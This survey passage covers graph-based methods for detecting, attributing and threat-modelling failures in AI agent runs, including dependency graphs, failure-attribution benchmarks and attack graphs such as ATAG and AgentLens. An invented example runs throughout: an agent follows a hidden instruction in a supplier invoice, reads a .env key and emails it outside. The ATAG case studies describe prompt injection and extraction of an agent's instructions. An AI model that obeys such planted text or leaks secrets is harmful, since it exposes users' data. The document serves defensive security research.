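Zhao drew only 25 counterfeits for each of the other five collections. The smallest p-value that 25 draws can produce is 1/26, or about 0.04, and the strictest threshold after correcting for six tests is about 0.008, so no single one of those collections could have passed. The near-zero average is stronger evidence against a useful difference than the lack of significant results.

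The result gives no reason to think that the exact connections matter to these measures. The graph may still be useful for prediction, because an analyst has to find the links to count how many earlier steps each step used.

### Predicting failure in a new collection

Zhao also trained the model on five collections and tested it on the sixth. The last column shows the results when Zhao also removed related collections from the training data, for example all the programming runs when testing on SWE-Gym.

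| Test collection | Run size | With real links | With counterfeit links | Lead of real links | Lead without related collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau-bench | 0.436 | 0.553 | 0.536 | +0.017 | +0.002 |
| SWE-agent | 0.624 | 0.691 | 0.689 | +0.002 | −0.003 |
| SWE-Gym | 0.359 | 0.590 | 0.481 | +0.109 | −0.036 |
| OpenHands | 0.699 | 0.696 | 0.697 | −0.002 | −0.001 |
| tau2-bench | 0.723 | 0.663 | 0.668 | −0.005 | −0.029 |
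| Websites | 0.766 | 0.643 | 0.594 | +0.049 | No related collection |

The model using run size alone scored below 0.5 on tau-bench and SWE-Gym, so the relationship it had learned between length and failure was reversed there. A run that is long for a customer-service agent may be short for a programming agent. With the real graph added, the model scored above 0.5 on every collection, but its score for the website agents fell from 0.766 to 0.643.

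The model with real links also scored 0.028 higher on average than the model with counterfeit links (95% interval 0.021 to 0.036). Most of this lead came from SWE-Gym, where it reversed to 0.343 against 0.379 when the other programming runs were left out of training. Real links showed no clear lead on any of the five collections whose training data changed.

Removing the programming runs also shrank the training set, from 2,738 runs to 1,538 for SWE-Gym. Zhao can't tell how much of the reversal is due to the smaller training set and how much to the unfamiliar kind of task.

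The scores also depend on the classifier. With ordinary logistic regression, the four graph measures alone scored above 0.5 on every new collection. They fell below 0.5 on two collections with gradient-boosted trees, and on four with a version of logistic regression that fits curves.

### From the June version to the October version

The June 2026 version of GRADE made stronger claims in its abstract. It said that the dependency graph predicts failure where run size is a weak predictor, and that the graph stays above chance on every new class of agent while run size fails. It treated the second result as evidence of a signal that carries over between kinds of agent.

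The October version still reports both patterns for ordinary logistic regression, but withdraws much of the interpretation. Part of the first pattern may arise because the gain is the combined score minus the run-size score, so a low run-size score tends to go with a large gain. When Zhao shuffled the combined scores among the six collections, 56% of the shuffles produced a relationship at least as strong as the real one. Zhao now concludes that a gain over run size doesn't by itself show that the links' exact positions are responsible.

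Readers who know only the June abstract will therefore overrate the graph. The later version is also more useful to other researchers, because any study that claims a benefit from structure could use its curved baselines and counterfeit graphs.

### A graph that did beat a random one

*From Sequence to Structure* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result. Its system, RUPA, estimates how likely an agent is to fail by passing uncertainty along a graph. An agent step starts with a score based on the model's uncertainty about its next tokens. A tool result gets a score based on signs of trouble, such as an error or an empty reply.

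RUPA then links each step to some of the earlier ones. A link can mean, for example, that a step repeats an earlier action, continues it, or responds to an error. The risk a step inherits is roughly a weighted average over those links:

inherited risk = Σ (weight × earlier step's risk) / Σ weight

The weight depends on the type of link and falls by 20% with each extra step of distance. Suppose an agent takes a confident step in response to a tool error three steps earlier. The error has a risk of 0.9, and the step just before the confident one has a risk of 0.2. RUPA's base strengths are 0.85 for a response to an error and 0.35 for simple succession. Leaving out the smaller terms, the weights are 0.85 × 0.8² ≈ 0.54 and 0.35, and the inherited risk is about 0.63. The earlier error keeps the risk high even though the agent now seems confident.

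Ma, Cao and colleagues tested RUPA with six models on customer-service, command-line and general-assistant tasks. Its average AUROC was 0.010 to 0.048 higher than that of the best rival for each model. For one of them, MiniMax-M2.7, they also changed the graph:

| Version of RUPA | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.718 |
| Half of the links removed | 0.705 |
| No passing of uncertainty | 0.689 |
| Random links | 0.681 |
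| No graph | 0.678 |

Random links were almost as bad as no graph, so in this case it did matter which steps the links connected. An agent based on Qwen3.5-27B solved 21% of the command-line tasks when it generated several possible actions and took the one RUPA rated least uncertain, compared with 11% when it chose at random.

But most of RUPA's links aren't dependency edges. A repetition link records that two steps are alike, and a feedback link records that something went wrong. Randomising these links removes signs that an agent is stuck in a loop or has just hit an error, and those signs could predict failure without any information about which step used which result. The comparison also covers only one model, and the paper gives no margin of error for it. None of the rival methods was a simple count of steps, although Zhao's baseline shows how well such counts can perform.

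### What the negative results leave open

Zhao's counterfeit test applies to four summary measures and a logistic regression, and graph networks gave a somewhat different result. Zhao trained two graph networks with and without the dependency links. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the real links helped more, or did less harm, than random ones. The random graphs kept only the total number of links, so the real links' advantage could have come from the number of earlier steps each step used. The average effect of the links was small in any case, at +0.015 for one network and −0.008 for the other.

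Those networks also received no text, only each step's type, its position in the run, and whether it read or wrote data. Zavrak's networks received the text but no counterfeit links. A test with both text and counterfeit links would be more informative, because a detector can recognize the link from step 3 to step 5 of the invented run as alarming only if it can also detect that step 3 read a key.

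Both studies also measure how well a classifier reproduces a label for the whole run, and neither tests explicit flow rules. With the counterfeit graph above, the rule against sending secrets outside the company would miss the theft because the link from .env to the last email is gone, even though two of GRADE's four measures are unchanged. The position of the link matters by definition for such a rule, but how often software can find that link in a real log still needs to be measured.

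### Reading the record as a separate skill

Guard models usually receive a run as structured text, such as JSON, which nests names and values inside brackets. *TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 general language models and 7 specialised safety systems could spot problems partway through a run. The benchmark has more than 1,000 cases in 12 categories, including prompt injection, privacy leaks and invented information.

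Success correlated strongly (0.79) with scores on tests of handling structured data, and hardly at all with resistance to jailbreaks. The general models also consistently beat the specialised ones. Training a guard to recognise harmful conversation may therefore do little to help it follow nested tool calls. The correlation doesn't prove that skill with structured data causes the success, since more capable models may be better at both.

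A graph might help such a guard by stating the links explicitly, so that the model wouldn't have to infer them from the brackets. But the model might also misread the graph, as it does other structured formats. Chen and colleagues tested neither possibility, but they found that accuracy held up in longer runs and even improved at later steps, once the guard could see the agent's actual behaviour as well as descriptions of its tools.

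## Can a graph show which step caused the failure?

A detector can correctly flag that a run went wrong without showing an engineer what to fix. Finding the responsible step is a separate task called failure attribution. It normally starts from a run that has already failed, and it needs different evidence from detection, because an unusual step may have had no effect on the outcome. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore uses anomaly scores only to choose suspicious steps. Language-model judges then examine those steps in context and make the final attribution.

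### The decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, proposed a definition that later studies have adopted. Take a failed run and replace the action at step t with a correct one. Keep every earlier step as it was, and adjust the later ones to fit the correction. If the new run succeeds, step t was a decisive error. A run can have several, so the definition picks the earliest:

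t* = the smallest t for which Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ with step t corrected) = 0

Here Z is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one.

Suppose an agent makes a pointless search at step 2, misreads a price at step 4 and reports a wrong total at step 6. Correcting either step 4 or step 6 would give the right total, so the decisive error is step 4, the earlier of the two. The search at step 2 didn't affect the total.

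This assumes that the agent would still misread the price after a better step 2. But Zhang, Yin and colleagues write that the later actions change "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this would also repair step 4 and make the harmless search the decisive error. People who label runs have to use their judgement to ignore such slips.

### Why a dependency edge isn't a cause

The graph of the invented run has an edge from the invoice to each email. These edges show that the invoice could have influenced both emails, but not that it made either of them go wrong.

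The source can also be correct and the later step at fault, as when an agent reads a correct price but adds it up wrongly. *BLADE* (2026) likewise objects that the dependencies in earlier graph methods don't establish whether the later step used its source correctly. To show that an earlier step caused a failure, someone has to change that step and see whether the outcome changes. The edges are still useful for choosing which steps to change.

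### Labelling failures by hand

Zhang, Yin and colleagues also built Who&When, the standard test for failure attribution. It contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents answering questions that often require web searches. An algorithm designed the teams for 126 of the runs, which have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and have 5 to 130 steps.

Three experts divided the runs among themselves. For each run, they named the agent most responsible, the decisive step and the reason. They marked any label they doubted, discussed the doubtful labels until everyone agreed, and then checked each other's work. This took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per run.

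Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels, and the experts disagreed on some labels before discussing them. The published labels don't show this uncertainty, so when a method picks a different step from the experts, its choice may sometimes be reasonable.

In the first tests on Who&When, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues ran themselves, the best results both came from GPT-4o. It named the right agent 53.5% of the time when it read the whole log at once, and the right step 14.2% of the time when it judged one step at a time. Guessing would have found the step 11.6% of the time, averaged the same way. Naming the agent is easier because, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out, the same agent may act many times, so a method can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent.

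Those scores are now mainly of historical interest. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 found the decisive step in 46.4% of the short runs when given the whole log. GPT-4o had found it in 13.5% with the same approach. A graph method now has to beat 46.4% to be worth the extra work.

A random guess is also a weak baseline if the labelled errors tend to fall at particular positions in a run. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* therefore reports attribution scores as the gain over a guess based only on a step's position.

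### Walking back along dependencies

Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FALAT*, use a language model to trace an error back to its source:

1. The model writes down how the task should go, given the question, the agents' roles, the tools and the wrong final answer. It doesn't have the intermediate steps yet, so the agents' faulty reasoning can't mislead it.
2. It summarises the run at three levels of detail and picks out steps that depart from this expectation or contradict themselves.
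3. It labels the relation between each pair of suspicious steps. A later step may build on the earlier one, repeat it, correct it, ignore it or introduce a new error. The earlier step may also lead to a dead end.
4. It keeps up to three candidates and asks whether each one introduced the error and whether correcting it would have rescued the run. It chooses the earliest that passes.
5. It compares this choice with the two steps on either side.

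The labels in stage 3 separate the source of an error from the steps that passed it on. If step 6 builds on a misread price from step 4, the error is traced to step 4. Removing these labels cut step accuracy on the short runs from 42.0% to 37.3%. Removing the three-level summary cut it to 31.7%, so the summary seems to have mattered more.

Stage 4 does not actually test cause and effect, because the model only judges what a correction would have done. Rafi and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can miss dependencies between distant steps, since it summarises the run in separate windows.

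FALAT's best step accuracy was 46.0% on short runs and 29.1% on long ones. The paper compares this with scores from a 2025 study in which older models simply read the runs. The best of these, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 38.8% and 18.9%. FALAT used newer models, so this comparison can't separate the benefit of the method from the benefit of a better model.

### A graph with three levels

*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents CHIEF, which divides the task into subtasks, subtasks into agents' turns, and turns into steps. Links connect the parts at each level, and the links between steps record what data passed from one to the other.

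A language model then writes a goal and acceptance criteria for every subtask. CHIEF goes through the subtasks from last to first, marks those that missed their criteria, and looks for faulty agents and steps only inside those. Finally, it screens these candidates and drops errors that the agents later corrected. CHIEF blames a step if it produced a bad result from good inputs, but if the inputs were already bad, it traces the data back to where they first went wrong.

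The graph alone produced a modest part of CHIEF's gain in accuracy. Most of the gain came from the search and the screening, which worked much better together than either did alone. When CHIEF had the correct answer to the question, it identified the step that caused the failure in 52.0% of short runs, compared with 13.5% for a plain reading. Adding only the graph to the plain reading raised accuracy to 24.6%.

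CHIEF divides up the task using worked solutions retrieved from the two benchmarks that supplied Who&When's questions. It leaves out the question under analysis. A company would rarely have examples this similar to its own agents' tasks.

Without being given the correct answer, CHIEF identified the step that caused the failure in 45.6% of short runs and 29.3% of long ones, using DeepSeek V3.2. Rafi and colleagues reran it with the same model and got 30.0% and 10.3%. When Bakish and colleagues ran CHIEF with Claude Opus 5, it scored 45.2% and 19.0%, slightly worse on both sets than Opus 5 reading the plain log. On this evidence, CHIEF helps an older model but not a current one.

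### Influence graphs

Bakish and colleagues let a language model choose the shape of the graph for each failed run. The model groups steps into nodes, each with a summary and, as in AgentGraph, a reference to the log entries it covers. It links two nodes when the later one reused something from the earlier one in a way connected with the failure. Each link's label describes what was reused and what went wrong as a result. A critic then checks the graph against the log.

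A second model starts from a suspicious node and works backwards. It moves the blame to an earlier node only if the log shows the error described on the link. The graph is already a partial diagnosis, because the first model must infer what went wrong before it can add these links.

This paper does include a plain reading by a current model. The table shows step accuracy on the short runs:

| What the model reads | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
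|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 46.4% | 20.6% | 19.8% |
| Same log, with each agent's consecutive steps grouped | 48.8% | 48.4% | 45.2% |
| Influence graph, with tools for searching the log | 55.2% | 54.0% | 53.2% |

For the two older models, most of the improvement came from grouping the steps, which involves no dependency links. This may be because they found the mistake but miscounted the steps. Sonnet 4, for example, named the right agent in 76% of the cases where it got the step wrong. Grouping added little for Opus 5, which found the right step in 11 more of the 125 runs with the full system than with the plain log.

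Some of those 11 may not come from the links. The reader of the graph could open individual log entries and search them, while the reader of the plain log had to answer in a single call. When Opus 5 also had to read the finished graph in a single call, it scored 50.4%. A fairer comparison would give a model the same search tools without the graph. A test with false links, like Zhao's counterfeit graphs, would show whether the links matter.

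The next table puts those first GPT-4o results beside the results from 2026. None of these methods had the correct answer to the question.

| Method | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs | Agent, long runs | Step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, whole log (2025) | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o, step by step (2025) | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
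| Claude Opus 5, whole log | 67.2% | 46.4% | 50.0% | 22.4% |
| Claude Opus 5, step by step | 54.4% | 42.4% | 58.6% | 25.9% |
| CHIEF, DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.8% | 45.6% | 72.4% | 29.3% |
| FALAT, best model for each score | 68.0% | 46.0% | 73.0% | 29.1% |
| Influence graphs, Claude Opus 5 | 71.2% | 55.2% | 63.8% | 29.3% |

Engineers most need help with long runs. Out of 58 long runs, the influence graph found the right step in only two more than the better plain reading did. All of these methods still miss the step in about seven out of ten of them.

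Scores look better when near misses count as correct. The influence graphs pointed to a step within three steps of the labeled one in 84% of the short runs. But those runs have at most ten steps, so always guessing step 5 would be close enough whenever the labeled step is between 2 and 8.

### Runs with several errors

Suppose an agent adds up two invoices and misreads both. If someone corrects one reading but the agent still misreads the other, the total is still wrong, so neither reading is a decisive error, even though either alone would have made the total wrong. Deleting one action at a time from an embedded run can miss both errors for the same reason. Rafi and colleagues define the target more generally as the smallest set of steps whose correction would make the run succeed, which here contains both readings. Who&When has only one labelled step per run, so it can't test whether a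 method finds sets of several steps.

Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026), in *EDGE*, look for all the errors in a run. The nodes in their graph are kinds of error, such as misreading a tool's output, and a link from A to B means that A tends to lead to B. To build it, they use runs in which people have already labelled the errors. The weight of a link is

w(A→B) = √(share of runs with both in which A came first × rise in the frequency of B when A is present)

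For example, suppose B occurs in 60% of the runs with A and 20% of those without it, and A comes first in 75% of the runs that contain both. The weight is √(0.75 × (0.6 − 0.2)) ≈ 0.55.

This is only a correlation, so Hou and colleagues test the more promising links by intervention. A language model repairs error A in a real run and continues the run from there. One judge checks that A is gone, and another checks whether B still occurs. If B disappears in half of the repaired runs, the measured effect is 0.5.

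This is stronger evidence of cause than FALAT's imagined corrections, but the experiment reuses every original tool output, which avoids calling the tools again. If the repaired agent would have opened a different file, the experiment can't supply that file's contents. It therefore measures how one error affects the agent's later reasoning, but not the effects that come from changed tool outputs.

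The detector is a language model that reads a run together with the graph and lists the errors. It then looks again for errors that often follow the ones it found. On general question-answering runs with GPT-oss-120B, F1 for naming the kinds of error rose from 25.8 with a plain reading to 37.2 with this method. The score for getting both the kind and the place right rose from 4.6 to 9.5. On programming runs, F1 for the kinds rose from 22.1 to 30.1, but the combined score stayed at zero.

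So the graph helps the model list what went wrong much more than it helps the model locate where. Even the improvement in listing errors may be overstated, because Hou and colleagues built the graph from all the labelled runs, including those they used for testing. The models they tested include GPT-oss-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025.

### Small graph networks

A graph network can also replace the language model. *Beyond LLM-Based Reasoning* (Li, Bei and colleagues, 2026) presents AFANet, a graph network with only 65,000 trainable parameters. Each node is one agent's turn, described by its text embedding, its position and measures of how much it differs from the rest of the conversation. Edges connect neighbouring turns and turns by the same agent, so they don't record which turns depend on which. The network identifies the faulty agent and the kind of error, but not the step.

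AFANet was trained on runs from AEGIS-Bench's training set. On the test set, it identified the agent responsible for the failure with an F1 of 74.2, compared with 76.5 for the best fine-tuned language model and 42.0 for the best one that was prompted without fine-tuning. AFANet processed the test set in about a second, while a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters took more than three minutes.

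AFANet's F1 fell to 37.9 on Who&When, which it had not seen in training. Of the 21 language-model results in the comparison, 19 were higher, and all came from models released in 2025 or earlier. AFANet is therefore an option that needs little compute for a system with plenty of labelled failures, but there is little reason to trust it on an unfamiliar system. Removing all the links lowered its F1 for identifying the responsible agent to 71.3 on AEGIS-Bench and 32.2 on Who&When, so the links help somewhat.

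### Finding the step in the text

A model can also learn to find the step that caused the failure without a graph, but it needs many examples with labelled steps. These labels are expensive and often ambiguous, as *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, avoid this problem by planting the errors themselves. They take a good run, insert an error at a chosen step, which becomes the label, and have a language model continue from there. The error might be a false conclusion, a pointless loop, or carrying on after the task is finished.

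Liu, Zhang and colleagues made 31,742 faulty runs this way and paired each with its original. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to read a run, judge whether it is faulty, and give the number of the first faulty step. An agent could use this number to return to the point just before the error instead of starting again. They report that their model beats general-purpose models at detecting faulty runs and finding the first faulty step.

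When people checked 500 of the runs, they agreed with the labelled position of the error in 94.5% of cases. This is a much clearer result than experts got with Who&When, but locating the error is easier when each run has one deliberately planted error. The labels also differ from decisive-error labels because they can mark a step that caused no failure. A run with a pointless loop, for example, still completes its task. The model that continued each run was told to stay consistent with the error, so the training data contain few examples of agents noticing a mistake and recovering.

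### What caused the theft?

The invented run might never reach any of these methods. Finance received the summary that the user asked for, so a checker that looked only at the task would call the run a success. Someone must first define the failure as the key leaving the company. Several corrections would then have prevented it:

| Correction | Would it stop the theft? | Is it a correction of the agent's action? |
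|---|---|---|
| Remove the hidden instruction from the invoice | Yes | No |
| Don't open .env at step 3 | Yes, unless the agent opens it later | Yes |
| Don't email the key at step 5 | Yes, unless the agent sends it later | Yes |

The agent was right to read the invoice at step 2, because the user had asked for a summary of it. Its first mistake was opening .env at step 3, so that step is the decisive error. The harm happened at the last email, but that step comes too late to be the decisive error.

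But the poisoned invoice started the theft, and it stays in the agent's prompt after someone corrects step 3. If the agent then continued by itself, it might follow the invoice's instruction at the next opportunity. In that case, correcting step 3 wouldn't have prevented the theft of the key, so step 3 wouldn't be decisive. Whether step 3 counts as decisive therefore depends on whether the later steps are the agent's own or ideal ones.

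The graph methods could also give different answers. FALAT would probably select step 3, because nobody would reasonably expect an agent to open .env to summarise invoices. CHIEF would detect that step 3 already had a bad input, and might attribute the failure to step 2 instead. An influence graph could support either answer, depending on whether the reader counted the invoice's text as an error in step 2. AFANet could identify only the agent responsible, not the step, and this run has just one agent.

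The studies above concern agents that failed at their tasks, and none tested these methods on thefts like this one. Even a correct answer of "step 3" would be incomplete for a security team, because the team might prefer to change something that isn't a step in the run, such as by filtering the invoice or removing the agent's access to .env.

### Rerunning from a step

The most direct way to test whether a step caused the failure is to correct it and let the agent continue with working tools. This takes a lot of resources, and if the agent sends emails or changes files, it also requires a safe copy of everything the agent can affect.

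The results also vary by chance, but the definition of a decisive error treats the outcome of a correction as fixed. If an agent restarted from step 3 succeeds 40% of the time without any correction, a single success after a correction is weak evidence that the correction helped. An engineer could restart the agent 20 times with the correction and 20 times without it and compare the success rates, but doing this for each step of a ten-step run would take 400 partial runs.

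FAMAS, a method from 2025, replays the whole task many times and looks for statistical differences between the replays. According to Wang, Wu and colleagues, it found the right step in 41.4% of Who&When's long runs, compared with 29.3% for CHIEF when both methods had the correct answer. It used about 432,000 tokens per long run, nearly eight times as many as CHIEF. It found the right step in only 23.8% of the short runs. Repetition therefore seems most worthwhile for long runs, where reading the log works worst.

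*AgentTether* (2026) describes a system that uses reruns to repair failures. After a failed run, it converts the log into a graph of what the agent observed, believed and did, and of the feedback it received. Detectors flag unusual parts of the graph, and a language model uses those parts to write a diagnosis and advice, which the agent receives at the start of its next attempt. The system can also correct the agent during that attempt. It keeps a record of the remaining problems and repeats the cycle until the agent completes the task or reaches a fixed number of attempts.

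A successful second attempt wouldn't prove the diagnosis right, since the agent might have succeeded without advice, or with only general advice to be careful. To find out, an engineer would have to restart some failed runs without advice and others with advice about a randomly chosen step.

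## How is an attack graph built for an AI agent?

Failure attribution starts after the harm is done. In the invented run, the key has already left the company by then. Analysts can use an attack graph to look for the same theft in advance, because they build the graph from a description of the agent's tools, permissions and weaknesses, not from a log. Some of its nodes are conditions, such as "the agent has read a secret", and edges lead from those conditions to what someone could do next.

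The invented run and its harmless twin have the same attack graph because the same agent produced both with the same permissions. The graph would include the theft even if every invoice the company received were honest. It therefore can't be used to identify the bad run, but it can help an engineer decide which permission to remove or which check to add.

### Attack graphs for computer networks

Security engineers developed attack graphs for computer networks. *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* (Swiler and Phillips, 1998) proposed a tool that finds the paths an attacker is most likely to complete, or could complete with the least effort. An engineer could also use it to test a change to the network before making it. The method builds the graph by matching a database of common attacks, broken into small steps, with a description of the network and a profile of the attacker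 (Swiler, *A graph-based network-vulnerability analysis system*).

Swiler and Phillips's patent, *Method and tool for network vulnerability analysis*, defines an edge as one action by an attacker "or unwitting assistant". An agent that follows instructions hidden in an invoice fits the description of an unwitting assistant well.

In 2002, teams that tested networks by attacking them still drew attack graphs by hand, which was impractical beyond about a hundred nodes, according to *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs* by Sheyner and colleagues. That paper automated the work with model checking, in which software searches a system's possible states for any that break a stated rule. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, by Jha, Sheyner and Wing, defines the graph as all the paths that end with the intruder achieving the goal. For the office agent, the rule might be "the key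 never leaves the company", and each way of breaking it would be a path in the graph.

If each node is a complete state of the system, the graph can grow very quickly. Twenty yes-or-no conditions give 2²⁰, or about a million, possible states. The alternative is to give each condition its own node, so twenty conditions need twenty nodes plus the actions that connect them. MulVAL, an open-source program from 2005, takes this approach, and *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) adapts MulVAL to AI agents.

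### Facts and rules

MulVAL uses Datalog, a simple logic language with facts and rules. A fact is a statement about the system, for example that a certain server runs a program with a known flaw. A rule gives a conclusion and the conditions under which it holds. MulVAL applies the rules to the facts, adds the conclusions as new facts, and repeats until nothing new follows.

In plain words, a rule for the theft in the invented run could be:

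*A secret can leak if the agent reads text that an outsider can write, and it can read a secret, and it can send data outside.*

The office agent meets all three conditions because suppliers write the invoices, the agent has permission to open .env, and it can email any address. The rule does not account for whether the model would obey a hidden instruction, so it can flag attacks that the model would not carry out. *ToolGuardian* (2026) similarly uses logic rules to vet tools and check calls. Seven of its test scenarios involve several steps, such as accessing credentials and then communicating with an outsider.

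Suppose the company also uses the agent to research suppliers online. In that job the agent can browse the web and fill in web forms but has no email. The rule now applies in two ways:

| Condition | Invoice job | Web research job |
|---|---|---|
| Text an outsider can write | Invoices | Web pages |
| A secret the agent can read | .env | .env |
| A way to send data outside | Email | Web forms |

The leak needs all three conditions in a column, and either column is enough. MulVAL's graphs represent this with two types of node. A rule node needs everything leading into it, while a conclusion node needs only one of the rules leading into it.

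### The probability of a leak

An analyst can attach a probability to each stage. These figures are invented:

| Stage | Invoice job | Web research job |
|---|---|---|
| The agent follows the outsider's text | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| It opens .env | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| It sends the key outside | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| All three | 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.12 | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05 |

If the two paths are independent, both fail with probability 0.88 × 0.95 = 0.836, so an attacker who tries both succeeds with probability 0.164. An attacker who can try only one would choose the invoice and succeed with probability 0.12. Jha and colleagues calculate an attacker's probability of success by treating the graph as a Markov decision process, a model in which someone chooses each action and chance determines the result.

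### Which permission to remove

Removing one permission can have very different effects:

| Permission removed | Invoice path | Web path | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.164 |
| Emailing outside addresses | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Filling in web forms | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Reading .env | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both paths need access to .env, so removing that access blocks both. The company loses nothing by doing this, since neither job requires the file. Withholding the invoices would also block the first path, but the agent needs them to do its work.

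Larger graphs make this choice much harder. Jha and colleagues proved that finding the smallest set of security measures is equivalent to the minimum hitting set problem, which is to find the fewest items that include at least one from every list in a collection. Here, each path is a list of the permissions it needs. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Sheyner and Wing therefore use approximate solutions in *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs*.

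A greedy method repeatedly removes the permission that appears in the most remaining paths. This can remove more permissions than necessary. Suppose there are six paths. Three include permission B, the other three include permission C, and permission A appears in two of each. The greedy method removes A first because that cuts four paths, but it then has to remove both B and C to cut the last two, even though removing only B and C would have cut all six.

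Any such solution depends on the facts being accurate and complete. If another file contains a copy of the key and the analyst doesn't know about it, the true chance of a leak in the last row isn't zero.

### One weakness behind every stage

The multiplication is exact if each number is the chance that a stage succeeds once the earlier stages have succeeded. Suppose testers send the agent 200 poisoned invoices. The agent follows the hidden instruction in 60 cases, opens .env in 30 of those, and emails the key in 24 of those 30. The rates are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, and their product is 0.12, which equals 24 out of 200.

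If the testers instead measure each stage in a separate experiment, multiplying the rates assumes that the stages are independent. That is doubtful, because the same language model makes the decision at every stage. If three stages each succeed 30% of the time and are independent, the chance that all three succeed is 0.3³ = 0.027. But if the model follows certain wordings at every stage and ignores all others, the stages succeed or fail together, and the chance is 0.3, about eleven times higher.

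An agent's failure to separate instructions from the content it is working on could have this effect. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls this failure "instruction boundary collapse" and lists it as the main mechanism behind prompt injection and jailbreaking, and as a contributing factor in tool failures and in the spread of malicious information between agents.

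The probability that a chain succeeds can't exceed that of its least likely stage. For the invented paths, that gives:

| Assumption | Invoice path | Web path | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stages are independent | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.164 |
| One weakness drives every stage of both paths | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Worst case | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

In the second row, any attack that succeeds through the web would also succeed through the invoice, so the web path doesn't raise the overall probability of success. In the worst case, the two paths never succeed together, so the overall probability is the sum of their probabilities.

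*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) uses the worst case to check a running agent's actions. In its example, an agent removes private data from file A, merges the result with file B and sends it to a vendor. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9, the removal fails with probability 0.1, and file B is sensitive with probability 0.2. If these events are independent, the risk of a leak is 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272. The worst case is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, which occurs if the removal fails only when file A is sensitive and file B is not. If the company blocks any action with a risk of 30% or more, it would allow this one under the first calculation and block it under the second.

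Using the worst case can also block legitimate work whose real risk is much lower. Removing access to .env reduces every number in the table to zero, so there is no need to decide whether to use the worst case.

### ATAG

To use ATAG, an analyst specifies which agent in a multi-agent system receives the user's request, which tools each agent has, which agents pass data to each other, and which have contact with the internet. The analyst also specifies the language model behind each agent, that model's known weaknesses, and any missing checks on input or output. MulVAL then derives the attack graph from these facts.

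Ordinary software has public catalogues of known flaws, but Gandhi and colleagues found no equivalent for language models and started one. They took its 44 records, which covered 37 model versions, from three papers and their own tests. Each record describes the attack, the model version, the kind of tool involved, the damage and, where known, the success rate. One record gives a success rate of 64% for an attack on a small Llama 3 model.

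Every stage in ATAG's published rules requires the agent's model to have a weakness listed in this database. A new model with no records would therefore produce an empty graph, however vulnerable it was.

Gandhi and colleagues used ATAG on two applications, both based on GPT-4o-mini. The first plans trips with three agents that work in sequence. An attacker's instruction reached the first agent, the second visited the attacker's website, and the third put a false recommendation in the itinerary. The second application answers email with five agents. The attacker got it to reveal its own instructions and then send out details of the user's other emails.

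Both graphs contained every stage of these attacks. That is weak evidence, because Gandhi and colleagues designed the attacks themselves and wrote rules that follow them stage by stage. They didn't test whether ATAG finds attacks they hadn't thought of, or how many of its paths would fail in practice.

The rules also fit these two cases too closely. The rule for stealing data from the mailbox requires the application to have revealed its instructions first. If an engineer prevented that disclosure, the theft would disappear from the graph, even though a lucky attacker might still steal the data without seeing the instructions. The same rule requires a chain of several agents, so it wouldn't derive the theft in the invented run, which involves only one agent. To cover that run, an analyst would have to add a rule like the one above.

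In the trip planner's graph, the only missing check is on the first agent's input, and adding it would remove the whole path. But ATAG treats a check as either present or missing, so a filter that stopped half of all attacks would have the same effect on the graph as a perfect one.

ATAG also ranks paths by risk. It multiplies the scores along each path and takes the highest score when several rules lead to the same conclusion. This would give 0.12 for the invented example if the rules themselves add no further risk. Multiplying is especially doubtful in the two case studies because every agent used the same model.

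### AgentLens

*AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds the graph from an agent's source code instead of an analyst's description. A program parses the code and configuration files and makes a node for each component, such as the function that calls the language model or one that writes a file. An edge means one component calls another, passes data to it or controls whether it runs.

AgentLens then adds notes on weaknesses and guardrails to the nodes. To find weaknesses, it uses public databases of software flaws and has Claude Code, a programming agent, search the code by following ten sets of instructions for finding common risks. Guardrails are the existing defences of the agent being analysed, such as input filters and requests for human approval.

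A path runs from a place where outside content can enter to an operation that could do damage. For the office agent, it might start at the function that reads invoices and end at the one that sends email. AgentLens finds paths with a depth-first search, which follows each route as far as it goes before trying the next. It drops any path that lies entirely within another, and where several paths share the same start, end and weaknesses, it keeps only one.

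This grouping could discard the wrong path because it isn't based on guardrails. If two paths have the same start, end and weaknesses but only one includes an approval step, AgentLens might keep that one and drop the path without the approval step.

The remaining paths get a priority score:

priority = 0.7 × (severity / highest severity) − 0.3 × (length / greatest length)

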